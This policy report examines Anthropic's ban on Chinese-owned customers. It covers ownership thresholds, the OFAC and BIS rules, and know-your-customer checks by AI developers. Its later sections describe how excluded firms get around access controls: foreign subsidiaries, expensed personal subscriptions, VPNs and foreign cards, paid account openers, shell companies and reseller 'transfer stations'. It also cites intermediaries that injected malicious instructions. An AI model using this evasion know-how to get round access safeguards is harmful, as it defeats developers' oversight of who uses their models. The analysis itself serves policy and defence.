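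The evidence on xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is indirect. In September 2025, Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* quoted the lawyer Nicholas Cook, who called Anthropic's rule the first "formal, public prohibition of this kind" by a major US AI company. The Decoder and Tom's Hardware also described it as a first. If they were right, xAI had no public rule of this kind at the time. It could have adopted one in the ten months between then and Anthropic's claim, so for xAI the word "only" rests on Anthropic's statement.

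### Counting indirect and combined stakes

Suppose a Chinese parent owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a Dutch firm. One way to apply a 50% ownership test is to multiply the stakes. The parent then owns 36% of the Dutch firm (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), so the firm passes. The other way is to check for a majority at each link. The parent has a majority of the holding company, which has a majority of the Dutch firm, so the firm fails the test.

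Multiplying the stakes gives roughly the share of the Dutch firm's profits that belongs to the parent. It is a poor measure of power, because the parent can outvote everyone else in the holding company and, through it, everyone else in the Dutch firm. A parent can also easily defeat the measure by adding levels of ownership. If it keeps 70% at each of two levels, its multiplied stake is 49%. With four levels of 51%, the figure falls below 7%, although the parent can still win an ordinary shareholder vote at every level. A developer worried about what a parent can order its subsidiary to do should instead check who controls each company in the chain.

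The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) traces ownership through chains of companies when it applies sanctions. It keeps a list of blocked persons, meaning people and organisations with whom Americans may not do business. Under its 50% rule, a company also counts as blocked if blocked persons own half of it or more. In OFAC's example, a blocked person owns 50% of one company, which owns 50% of another. OFAC treats the second company as blocked too, because it counts the blocked person as indirectly owning 50% of it, rather than the 25% that multiplying the two stakes would give.

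Following the links can also miss a firm that multiplication would catch. If the Chinese parent owns 40% of the Dutch firm directly, and 40% of a holding company that owns the other 60%, multiplying and adding its stakes gives 64%. Under the link-by-link method, the holding company's stake doesn't count towards the parent's total because the parent has no majority in the holding company, so the total is only 40%. A developer could close both gaps by excluding any firm that fails either method.

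A separate problem arises when a firm has several excluded owners. If one owns 30% and another owns 25%, neither has a majority, but together they have 55%. JD Supra's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* explains that the Treasury combines such stakes, and that a seller can break the rule without knowing or intending it. Until August 2014, the Treasury's guidance was not to combine them, according to Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership*. The Treasury had to spell this out, so a developer's customers are unlikely to infer it from the words "directly or indirectly".

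If two owners are both in China, the same government can put pressure on both, so it makes sense to add their stakes together even if they are business rivals. It makes less sense if one is Chinese and the other Russian, since neither government can put pressure on the owners of a majority.

The Treasury's rule applies from 50% ownership, while Anthropic's ownership threshold is anything above 50%. A joint venture split equally between a Chinese and a German carmaker therefore falls below Anthropic's threshold, but the Treasury's rule would cover it if the Chinese partner were on the sanctions list. Both thresholds can apply to the same customer, because Anthropic's commercial terms separately forbid customers to give access to anyone covered by US sanctions.

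The table applies each method to an excluded owner. The middle columns use Anthropic's threshold of more than 50%, and the last column treats the excluded owner as if it were on the Treasury's list.

| Who owns the Dutch firm | Stakes multiplied | Majorities followed link by link | Treasury's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holding company with 60%, in which the excluded parent has 60% | Passes (36%) | Fails | Fails |
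| The excluded parent with 40%, and a holding company with 60%, in which the parent has 40% | Fails (64%) | Passes (40%) | Passes (40%) |
| Two excluded companies, with 30% and 25% | Passes unless added | Passes unless added | Fails (55%) |
| An excluded company and a German company, with 50% each | Passes (50%) | Passes (50%) | Fails (50%) |

### The BIS affiliates rule and its suspension

BIS adopted the Treasury's method for export controls in September 2025. Before that, an entry on the Entity List covered a company's branches but not its legally separate foreign subsidiaries, unless BIS listed those too. A listed company could set up a new foreign company and buy through it until BIS listed the new one. The affiliates rule, published in the Federal Register as *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), automatically extended the restrictions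 to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. It did the same for companies owned by listed military end users and certain sanctioned parties.

BIS chose the 50% threshold to match the Treasury's, so that exporters could reuse checks they were already making. It did not argue that control begins at 50%, and it invited comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

It also treats a significant minority stake held by a listed company, or a shared board member, as a "red flag" that requires the exporter to investigate further. If the exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much, it must determine the size of the stake, apply for a licence or qualify for an exception. Anthropic's announcement has no equivalent instruction for a customer whose ownership nobody can establish.

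The rule took effect on 29 September 2025. Six weeks later, BIS suspended it from 10 November, initially until 9 November 2026, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The suspension was part of a US-China trade truce known as the Busan Agreement. The National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce on 23 September 2026. BIS then extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Dechert, notes that BIS has not changed the rule's text and that the requirements will return unless it acts again.

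Even if in force, the affiliates rule would exclude far fewer companies than Anthropic's rule. It covers listed parties and their subsidiaries, so a Chinese-owned shipping company is not covered if none of its owners is listed. Anthropic's rule treats every company headquartered in an excluded location as an excluded owner. The November 2026 rule on rented chips is closer to Anthropic's, because it covers any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Anthropic's rule also does not depend on trade talks, although the company can change it at any time.

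### Hard cases

A Chinese company could own 49% of a Dutch software firm's shares but hold about 91% of the votes (490 of every 541) if each of its shares carried ten votes and every other share carried one. A rule that counts only shares would miss this, whether its threshold is 50% or just above it. Anthropic's general wording probably covers it, because the special shares are part of the ownership structure and give the company control. BIS would treat the stake as a red flag only if the Chinese company were a listed party. A developer can avoid disputes over such cases by counting votes as well as shares, and by treating the right to appoint most of the directors as control. A right to veto a merger doesn't give the same control, because its holder can block a decision but can't order anyone to hand over data.

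Control can also come from a contract. Suppose Dutch investors own all of the software firm, but a Chinese lender supplies most of its money and chooses its chief executive under the loan agreement. The lender's stake is 0% however shares are counted, so a share threshold wouldn't apply. Anthropic's general wording doesn't clearly apply either, because it refers to control through "ownership structures" and the lender owns no part of the firm. BIS's red flags also include "other indicia of control", but they would apply only if the lender were a listed party.

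A developer could extend its rule to firms controlled through shares, contracts or any other means. Read literally, that might exclude a parts supplier that sells most of its output to one Chinese factory and can't risk offending it. If the rule listed the powers that count as control, such as choosing the chief executive or having access to the firm's data, it would cover a lender with those powers but not the supplier.

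Founders who leave China are a hard case for another reason, because whether a rule covers their firm can change while its shareholders stay the same. Suppose two Chinese citizens move their start-up from Hangzhou to Singapore and own all of it. The firm passes a location test if its users are in Singapore, and it passes Anthropic's share count because no company owns it. A nationality test would still exclude the founders, no matter how completely they had left China.

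Under Anthropic's general wording, the result depends on whether anyone still controls the firm from China. The answer is probably no if the founders live in Singapore, but it may be yes if one of them still runs the business from Hangzhou. As the Manus case showed, registration in Singapore may not end Beijing's reach, so a rule meant to keep data from a state would need to cover where the founders, staff and servers are. The developer would have to check again when any of them moved.

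Anthropic's text applies most clearly to the European manufacturer with a Chinese majority owner, but the result is perhaps the least satisfactory. If a Chinese group owns 80% of a German machine builder, that stake alone excludes the company, even if all its engineers and customers are in Europe. If the company is already a Claude customer when the group buys it, it presumably loses eligibility once the sale goes through, since the terms require compliance for as long as the customer uses the service. OpenAI's location test would admit the company, and the BIS affiliates rule would cover it only if the Chinese group were on one of the lists.

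Excluding the machine builder makes sense if the aim is to keep data out of a state's reach, because the owner can replace the managers and ask for the files. It does little to prevent distillation, since the company trains no models. Under the affiliates rule, a company restricted because of its owner can ask BIS to modify the listing. Anthropic's announcement offers no such procedure for companies. If it did, the machine builder could apply to keep using Claude to translate its manuals, but Anthropic would have to examine each application and decide how much to trust the applicant's answers.

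## Checking who the customer is before granting access

To apply an ownership test, a seller must find out who owns a customer it may know only from a web form. Banks have the same problem, and several proposals for AI copy their know-your-customer (KYC) procedure. Under these proposals, the seller would identify the person opening the account, confirm that the company exists, trace its beneficial owners, compare the names with official lists, and review the payment and the intended use. It would then set limits according to risk and repeat the checks when something changes. Judging by their published instructions, OpenAI and Anthropic examine some customers' identity papers carefully but ask much less about who owns the company.

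### The person and the company

OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations in April 2025 and offered advanced models to those that passed, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported. A representative photographs an original government document, such as a passport, and may also have to take a selfie that matches the portrait. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires the document to come from a country or territory that OpenAI supports, and rules out scans, screenshots and digital driving licences.

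Anthropic followed in April 2026 with an identity check run by the company Persona, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. The check accepts documents from most countries. The Free Press Journal mentions reports that Anthropic demands documents from accounts it has flagged as suspicious. Anthropic confirms that it asks for documents, but says only that users may have to verify their identity when using certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons.

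Identity checks take most honest customers a few minutes, but a failed check can prevent them from applying again. This happened to a customer posting on OpenAI's forum as ryanlldridge, who had submitted a screen capture instead of a photograph of the ID card. OpenAI does not let anyone override a result by hand, though rejected customers keep the access they already had.

An excluded company can get past an identity check by asking an employee abroad or paying a stranger to open the account. OpenAI makes this more expensive by letting each person verify only one account or organisation. In 2025 the limit was one organisation every 90 days, according to *OpenAI Launches API Organization Verification for Advanced Access*. If each of the 20,000 fraudulent accounts in the network Anthropic described had needed a different passport holder, the operator would have had to recruit 20,000 people.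 Didit, which sells identity checks, concedes that a determined attacker can still recruit people or buy verified accounts, but argues that false accounts would no longer be almost free.

OpenAI may ask for a company's legal name, address and tax or registration number, and compare them with official records to confirm that the company exists. It may also ask the representative to prove that they can act for the company. Anthropic also asks for a name, address and registration number. An established firm can easily provide these, but a freelance programmer may have no registered company. The check catches invented companies but not shell companies, which have no real business of their own but do exist and have genuine papers.

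In February 2026 Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It did not explain what the stricter checks involve. Start-ups are hard for any seller to verify, because a real one that opened last month has as few records as a fake one.

### Finding the beneficial owner

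Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists shareholders or beneficial owners among the information it tells companies to have ready. OpenAI's review may include business documents and "compliance or risk screening", which could reveal an owner, but a company can apparently pass without naming one. This is a bigger problem for Anthropic because its rule, unlike OpenAI's, depends on ownership.

A thorough seller would ask for a chart of every company and person between the customer and whoever ultimately controls it, showing the shares and votes each one holds. It would also ask for an official register extract for each company and an identity document for each person at the top of the chart. A firm owned by its two founders could provide this in an hour, while one owned through investment funds in four countries might need weeks and a lawyer. The check can still fail if a nominee, who holds shares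 in their own name for someone else, signs a false declaration.

The best evidence of how easily someone can obtain a company with a hidden owner comes from an experiment described in *Global Shell Games*. Three political scientists, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, posed as 21 fictitious consultants and emailed 7,466 enquiries to 3,773 company-formation agents, which set up companies for clients, in 182 countries. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the agent needed. International rules against money laundering require that authorities be able to find a company's real owner, which in practice depends on agents collecting those documents. The researchers randomly varied the emails, so that some agents heard from an ordinary consultant in a country such as Sweden and others from one in Uzbekistan who worked in government procurement and wanted secrecy.

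Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for none. When unanswered emails are also counted, 8.4% of enquiries in the international sample produced an offer of a company without any documents, so a client would need about 12 enquiries on average to get one. If every enquiry had the same independent chance, 30 emails would produce at least one such offer about 93% of the time. In a separate sample of 1,722 American agents, only ten demanded certified documents, and 41.5% of those that replied asked for no documents of any kind.

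Mentioning the international rules, or the penalties for breaking them, did not make agents more likely to demand certified documents. Offering extra money for confidentiality lowered the rate of such demands from 19% to 14% of enquiries. But it also made agents less likely to offer their services without requiring any documents, so the money did not simply buy anonymity.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared this first round, from 2010–11, with a second in 2020–21 that used about 5,400 enquiries. Offers without documents rose from 8.7% to 10% of enquiries, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two groups of agents differed, so compliance may not really have fallen, but a decade of stricter rules had produced no visible improvement. The main reform of that decade was public ownership registers, which required no proof, so the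 British register could include an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

The experiment recorded offers made by email, and some agents might have asked for papers before completing a sale. It also tested formation agents, not AI developers. Still, a developer that accepts a registration number is relying on whatever the agent checked. The place where the company was formed can help the developer decide how much more to ask. In the first round, a client had to approach more than 25 agents in tax havens to find one that wanted no documents, but only about ten in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) also found that agents in OECD countries complied less than those in tax havens. A developer that questions a Cayman Islands company closely and lets a Delaware one through is probably making a mistake.

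American ownership records have also become less complete. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 initially required a wide range of companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury agency. Supporters hoped the reports would expose the abuse of shell companies, according to Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*. In August 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted US companies and announced that it would delete the information it already held on Americans, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this would relieve millions of law-abiding owners without compromising national security.

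Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that only some companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States must still report their owners, and they need to report only the foreign ones. A new Delaware company formed by a Chinese group therefore has no duty to report, but the group's Singapore subsidiary may have one if it registers in Delaware. FinCEN's database was never public, so AI developers could not have searched it. The change affects them mainly because investigators now have less ownership information to use when a developer reports a suspicious customer.

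### Lists, payment and stated use

Once the seller has names, it can compare them with the BIS Entity List and the Treasury's list of blocked persons. Honest customers don't notice this check unless their name resembles a listed one, in which case someone has to compare addresses or dates of birth. Chinese names produce many false matches because names written with different characters can have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet. Screening finds only listed parties, so it misses a shell company formed last month and many of the Chinese-owned companies that Anthropic's rule excludes.

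A payment from a bank account in the company's name is better evidence of who the customer is than a card number, because the bank has presumably done its own KYC check. But Findley, Gullo and colleagues report that, in a related study, banks opening accounts for shell companies were also remarkably insensitive to a customer's risk. A payment doesn't identify the company either when employees pay with their own money and claim it back, as ByteDance's engineers reportedly did.

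A customer can easily lie about its intended use, but the lie may have legal consequences. LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, thinks that distillation is very unlikely to support a trade secret theft claim under current US law, but that false identities or misrepresented credentials could support a civil or criminal claim under computer fraud law. This gives the seller a reason to ask customers about their owners and purposes even when it can't verify the answers.

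### Setting limits and checking again

A seller can give different customers different amounts of access. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets verified security specialists use models that refuse fewer requests about hacking. In April 2026 OpenAI planned to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Individuals verify their identity online, and companies apply through their OpenAI representative. In an example OpenAI published, a user without this status asks GPT-5.5 for a program that exploits a known flaw, and the model refuses and directs the user to the programme.

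OpenAI has also released whole models in stages. In June 2026 it first gave GPT-5.6 to about twenty vetted organisations, after sharing their names with the US government, according to okhodjaev's *The Access List*, which draws on press reports. In September, GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations before ordinary subscribers could use it. The blogger Goryachev reports that the public version refuses advanced offensive security work, while vetted defenders can get a more permissive version through a programme called Daybreak. This vetting addresses the risk that a customer will use the model for hacking, but it can't replace an ownership check, because a competent and verified security team can belong to a company in an excluded country.

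For ordinary models, a seller could give new customers a low spending limit and ask for more evidence before raising it. This would hurt an honest start-up whose product suddenly became popular, and it would be less effective against an excluded company willing to open many small accounts.

A check can also go out of date, for example when a Chinese group buys a company that has already passed. The company's registration number and its representative's passport stay the same, so repeating the identity check would not reveal the new owner. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* explains that the company occasionally asks existing users for documents, and Anthropic includes verification in its routine checks. Neither company's instructions on verification mention a change of owner. A seller could require customers by contract to report such a change, and could follow updates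 in company registers. Honest customers would probably comply, but to find the others, the seller would have to monitor how customers use the model after sign-up.

### When a cloud company makes the sale

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells Claude and other models through a service called Bedrock. In October 2025 it opened the models on Bedrock to customers by default but still required each new customer to submit a one-time form for Anthropic's models, according to *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). The customer enters a company name, a website, an industry, the intended use and whether the users are inside or outside the company. A student can give a personal project page instead of a company website.

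AWS's *Request access to models* says customers get access immediately after submitting these details, which leaves no time for a person to check them first. One form can cover all the accounts in an organisation, and customers who connect through an alternative address called bedrock-mantle don't need to fill it in. The form has no field for owners, so, like Microsoft's billing condition for Claude on Azure, it would not stop a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore. AWS may know more from its dealings with the customer, but this helps Anthropic only if AWS looks for excluded owners and acts on what it finds.

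Even this light check can block legitimate customers. In *AWS India account not authorized when submitting Anthropic FTU form*, a customer in India said they could not get past the form and asked whether anyone in the country had solved the problem.

Anthropic could require its cloud partners to collect ownership information, or check each business itself before the partner switches Claude on. Both would slow sales, and the cloud company might not want to give a supplier its customers' details. According to Botcrawl, a cybersecurity website, OpenAI has warned that it might instead limit access to its most sensitive models through other companies' platforms, where it has less direct knowledge of who is using them and why.

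### Proposals for a common procedure

Researchers who propose know-your-customer checks for AI disagree mainly about what should trigger them. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) concerns companies that rent out computing power, not those that sell access to models. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that developers could vet anyone who wants a model with dual-use capabilities, which are useful for both legitimate work and serious harm. It bases these checks on those in banking, where customers with ties to high-risk countries face closer examination.

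Nvidia prefers a threshold based on volume. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes what appears to be Nvidia's safety policy, which provides for KYC screening of users with "high output needs" but doesn't define how much output counts as high.

Two proposals from early 2026 deal with AI tools for biology. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), would rate each tool by risk and match the checks on users to the rating. *Know Your Scientist*, by Feldman, Feldman and Anton, would have research institutions vouch for their own scientists and take responsibility for vetting them. It would also require monitoring of use.

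The broadest scheme is *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), published in October. It argues that current safety frameworks set out what developers should do as models become more capable but barely cover who may use them. It would sort models into access tiers using existing thresholds, such as developers' own capability tests and the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in training. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses systemic risk.

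Customers can easily evade a volume threshold by splitting the work. When banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers spread them over several days or accounts, according to the DeepMind paper. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 made about 670 exchanges each on average (16 million divided by 24,000). A check that began at 1,000 exchanges per account would have missed an account of average size. Capability thresholds avoid this problem because everyone who wants the model has to pass the check, however little they use it. However, this means many more harmless customers have to pass it too.

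A common minimum standard for customer checks would help, because an excluded company can go to whichever seller checks least. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests exploring one led by NIST, the US standards agency. A February 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, described distillation but made no recommendation on verifying accounts, according to Didit's *The Hydra Account Problem*.

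Banking is only a partly encouraging model for these checks. In 2021 the president of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international rules on money laundering, complained that most supervisors and banks make sure the forms are correct without focusing on the real risks (quoted in Findley, Gullo and colleagues). AI developers could easily end up doing the same.

### Privacy, small developers and people without papers

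A user who has submitted a passport and a selfie can no longer use the model under a pseudonym. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* notes that people tell chatbots their most private thoughts, and that Illinois law gives special protection to the kind of biometric data these checks collect. Anthropic replies that Persona holds the images and that Anthropic does not copy them. It promises to use them only to confirm identity and not to train models, though it may have to hand them over if it receives a valid legal demand.

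Using Persona reduces the number of copies, but a thief could still steal them from Persona. A seller that only wanted to keep out excluded companies could collect far less, for example by asking for documents from one representative of each business and none from private individuals. But that would leave open the route that ByteDance's engineers reportedly used.

Identity checks burden small developers more because they have no compliance staff. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a British defence think tank, lists exclusion among the consequences of treating access to AI as a security matter. NTI says the criteria should be transparent, defensible and consistently applied. OpenAI falls short of this because it gives rejected applicants no further details about why it rejected them, so a small firm may have to guess whether the problem was a blurred photograph or its business. Anthropic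 at least lets people contact it when verification fails and appeal if it bans their account.

Document rules can also bring back the nationality test that developers avoid in their terms. China is not one of OpenAI's supported countries, so a Chinese engineer in Toronto cannot verify with a Chinese passport, though she can use a Canadian driving licence or residence permit. A refugee with only a temporary paper document may have no ID that OpenAI accepts. Vouching, as in *Know Your Scientist*, could help someone whom a university or employer knows well, but not someone who works alone. It would also let excluded companies gain access through any institution that vouched carelessly.

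### One customer under light, medium and strict checks

Harbour Lane is a hypothetical software company with twelve employees that registered in Singapore three months ago and wants to spend $30,000 a month on a frontier model. A company in the British Virgin Islands owns all its shares, and a Singaporean businesswoman owns that company on paper. She secretly holds it for a group in Shenzhen that trains its own models. A seller with Anthropic's rule should therefore refuse Harbour Lane access.

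| Level | Evidence requested | What the seller learns | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Email address, payment card, a short form on the company and its plans | Only what Harbour Lane chooses to write | Full access within minutes |
| Medium | Registration number, the director's passport and selfie, names checked against lists | The company and its director exist, and neither is on a list | Access with a limit of $5,000 a month at first |
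| Strict | All of this, plus an ownership chart, register extracts, the owner's passport, and bank statements that show who funded the company | The businesswoman is the registered owner, but the money came from Shenzhen | Refusal, unless she can explain the payment |

The strict check succeeds only because of the bank statements. If the group had paid the businesswoman in advance and she had funded the company from her own account, the seller would probably have approved the company. The medium check does not identify the owner, but its spending limit means the group would need six such companies to get as much use as it wanted.

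Suppose that a strict check costs the seller and the applicant $2,000 in total, that one applicant in 200 is a front for an excluded company, and that the checks expose half of the fronts. Checking everyone would cost $800,000 per front exposed ($2,000 × 200 ÷ 0.5), and almost all of that would be spent on examining honest companies. If the seller checked only new companies with offshore owners and large orders, and one in ten of those was a front, the cost would fall to $40,000 per front exposed. But Harbour Lane's owners could then avoid the check by placing smaller orders or buying an older company.

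## How excluded firms still get access

In 2026 some of China's largest technology companies kept using Claude through an overseas office, expense claims or a cloud company. This took much less effort than the nominee and offshore company Harbour Lane's owners needed to hide from the seller. Smaller firms and individual programmers often buy access from transfer stations, at prices far below Anthropic's.

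### The Financial Times findings of July 2026

The Financial Times reported on 2 July 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese companies had found ways around Anthropic's ban. One was the payments company Ant Financial, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026).

Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts, which they used through the company's intranet. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* explains that the intranet connects to Ant's Singapore entity. A request typed in China could therefore pass a location check, and the Singapore entity, a real company, would pass a registration check. But Ant is well known, so Anthropic could have looked up who owns the entity and refused the account.

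Anthropic already knew about this route when it introduced the ownership test. In May, Qian (2026) wrote in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that the test had closed the subsidiary loophole. The Ant accounts suggest that the contract prohibited access through subsidiaries but did not stop it in practice.

In 2026 ByteDance began letting engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions, according to five employees. This kept the company's name off the accounts, and the engineers connected through VPNs. Anthropic blocks payments from Chinese banks, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), so the engineers presumably paid with foreign cards.

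According to OODA Loop's summary, ByteDance itself does not facilitate access to Claude. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it prohibits "accessing or facilitating access to Claude in unsupported regions". Paying for a subscription looks very much like facilitating access, though ByteDance could answer that the engineers choose the service and open the accounts themselves.

Other companies bought Claude through Microsoft's Azure platform, using subsidiaries registered in Singapore. Several Chinese groups spend heavily with Microsoft, including Ant, Meituan and Tencent. ByteDance has been its biggest AI customer in recent years and spends more than $1 billion a year on its AI and cloud services, mainly for OpenAI's models, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Standard's *Microsoft powers ByteDance and other Chinese tech giants with AI models*. Microsoft doesn't sell Anthropic's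 models in China, but a Singapore subsidiary can meet its billing condition. Microsoft almost certainly knows who owns customers of this size, so it could spot these purchases more easily than Anthropic can.

An Ant spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company develops its own models and does not rely on external ones for its core products. That statement is compatible with the later findings, because a programming assistant for staff is not a core product.

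These practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but not US or Chinese law, so the companies risked losing their accounts and perhaps being sued, but not being prosecuted. Ant used accounts tied to its own subsidiary, whereas a customer who invents an identity might break computer fraud law.

### Where transfer stations get their accounts

Programmers in China who open their own accounts often lose them. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes frequent complaints on Chinese social media about suspensions without warning, even from people who had used a VPN, a foreign phone number and a foreign card. A co-founder of a Beijing start-up told The Information that he lost access to Claude Code in the week after Anthropic began asking some users for photo identification, though he did not know whether that was the cause. He switched to OpenAI's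 Codex.

Transfer stations sell more dependable access. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who draws partly on informal conversations, describes a supply chain in which most businesses do only one or two jobs. Some suppliers register or buy accounts in bulk, while others provide foreign phone numbers or payment cards. The station's operator takes payment in yuan, spreads customers' requests over a pool of accounts, and replaces accounts before Anthropic closes them. One customer's requests may therefore come from several accounts that other customers also use.

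This division of labour makes the trade hard to stop. If Anthropic closes one station's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian thinks a replacement can be running within hours.

Because of identity checks, brokers now pay people to open accounts for others to use. In *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng spoke to people whom brokers had recruited on social media in November 2026. A 24-year-old woman earned 16,000 rupiah, about $1, for opening an account and buying a subscription with an email address and card that the brokers supplied. She never learned who would use it. Azwa, a university student, recruited about 20 others. Each completed job paid 50,000 rupiah, about $3, of which she kept 20,000. Some jobs failed because the card did not work or the applicant failed a face check.

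At that rate, finding a different person for each of 20,000 accounts would cost about $60,000, not counting subscriptions, failed attempts and the brokers' share. That is too much for an individual programmer but affordable for a company that wants millions of answers. The identity check does reduce the number of accounts that people open for themselves. Ivan Kopylov of the Russian company MWS AI estimated in Sostav's *90% россиян могли потерять доступ к Claude* that, after Anthropic tightened its rules for Russia in mid-November 2026, fewer than 5% of Russian users asked to verify their identity succeeded. The figure is only a rough guide, because he gave no method and his company's customers were turning to rival models.

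Resellers have also begun to set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States that sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon Web Services. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reports this, citing the South Korean newspaper The Chosun, which drew on The Information. A shell company costs more than an account opened by a stranger, but one business contract can presumably provide far more usage. The experiments with company-formation agents suggest that an agent who asks few questions would not be hard to find.

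Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the market. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of about 30 tenants in one office building in Beijing's Haidian district sell access to Claude and other models, but its source is a single occupant. DT Next repeats a claim that tens of thousands of such businesses exist nationwide, without saying who counted them. Qian notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026 and implies that Chinese users are part of the reason. Singapore is also a rich city with many regional head offices, so its ranking is weak evidence of Chinese use.

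### Why a transfer station can undercut Anthropic

Transfer stations usually charge about one yuan, or roughly 14 US cents, for usage that Anthropic prices at one dollar. Qian puts the usual discount at 70–90%. An operator that paid the official price would lose money on every sale, so it must get access more cheaply, deliver less than promised or earn money from something else.

Operators get cheap access through free credit for new accounts, other people's unused allowances, and discounts for companies or universities. They also split flat-rate subscriptions among several users. If a $200 monthly subscription allowed as much use as $2,000 would buy through the API, an operator could sell all of it for $300, 15% of the API price, and still make $100. Some accounts are opened with stolen or fraudulent cards and cost the operator almost nothing, but Qian could not establish how large a share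 they make up.

An operator can shortchange a customer by answering some requests with a cheaper model or by charging for more tokens than the customer used. Overcharging can also be unintentional. When a long conversation stays on one account, the developer can reuse stored work and charge less for the repeated text. If a station keeps moving the conversation between accounts, it loses this discount and the customer pays the full rate again.

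The third source of income may be customers' data. The operator can keep every request and reply, and a programmer's session contains real engineering problems, the model's attempts to solve them and often a sign of which attempt worked. A developer could use these records to train a model. Several Chinese developers have said publicly that cheap access is only a way to attract customers and that the profit comes from the records. Qian stresses that nobody has verified whether operators systematically sell the records, or to whom. Collections of Claude's reasoning of unclear origin circulate openly on Hugging Face.

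A large company risks more than a student does when an intermediary stores its requests. Its engineers' requests may contain unreleased code or working passwords, and it would usually have no idea who was storing them. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues, who examined 428 intermediaries and found that nine inserted malicious instructions for the customer's software and 18 misused passwords or keys that passed through them.

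These risks would explain why Ant and ByteDance relied on a subsidiary's accounts and personal subscriptions, which send requests to Anthropic directly rather than through an anonymous reseller. Qian still lists companies among the stations' customers. Some developers have built their own relays to avoid the risk.

### What customers of intermediaries receive

In 2026, two academic teams tested whether such services deliver the models they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, which sell indirect access to private models, even where the developer refuses it. These services don't document where their answers come from. The team searched the published code behind research papers from two 2024 conferences and found that, of 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. By following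 the web addresses to further projects, the team identified 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Individuals who were not open about their identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the team wrote its paper.

The team tested three popular services in depth, with eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each. It sent the same questions to all 24 combinations and compared the replies with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. In 11 of the 24, the replies most resembled a model other than the one advertised. For example, two services that claimed to supply GPT-5 returned answers most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

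The method wrongly flagged only 3% of honest services in a controlled test, so chance errors can explain very few of the 11 cases. In four cases, however, the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same family, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash, so not all 11 involved a cheap substitute.

Even a service that passes the fingerprint test can give poor answers. All three services appeared to supply Gemini 2.5 Flash to customers who ordered it, but the model answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through them, against 83.82% through Google's own API. The researchers could not determine why, but a service might, for instance, change the model's settings or add its own instructions.

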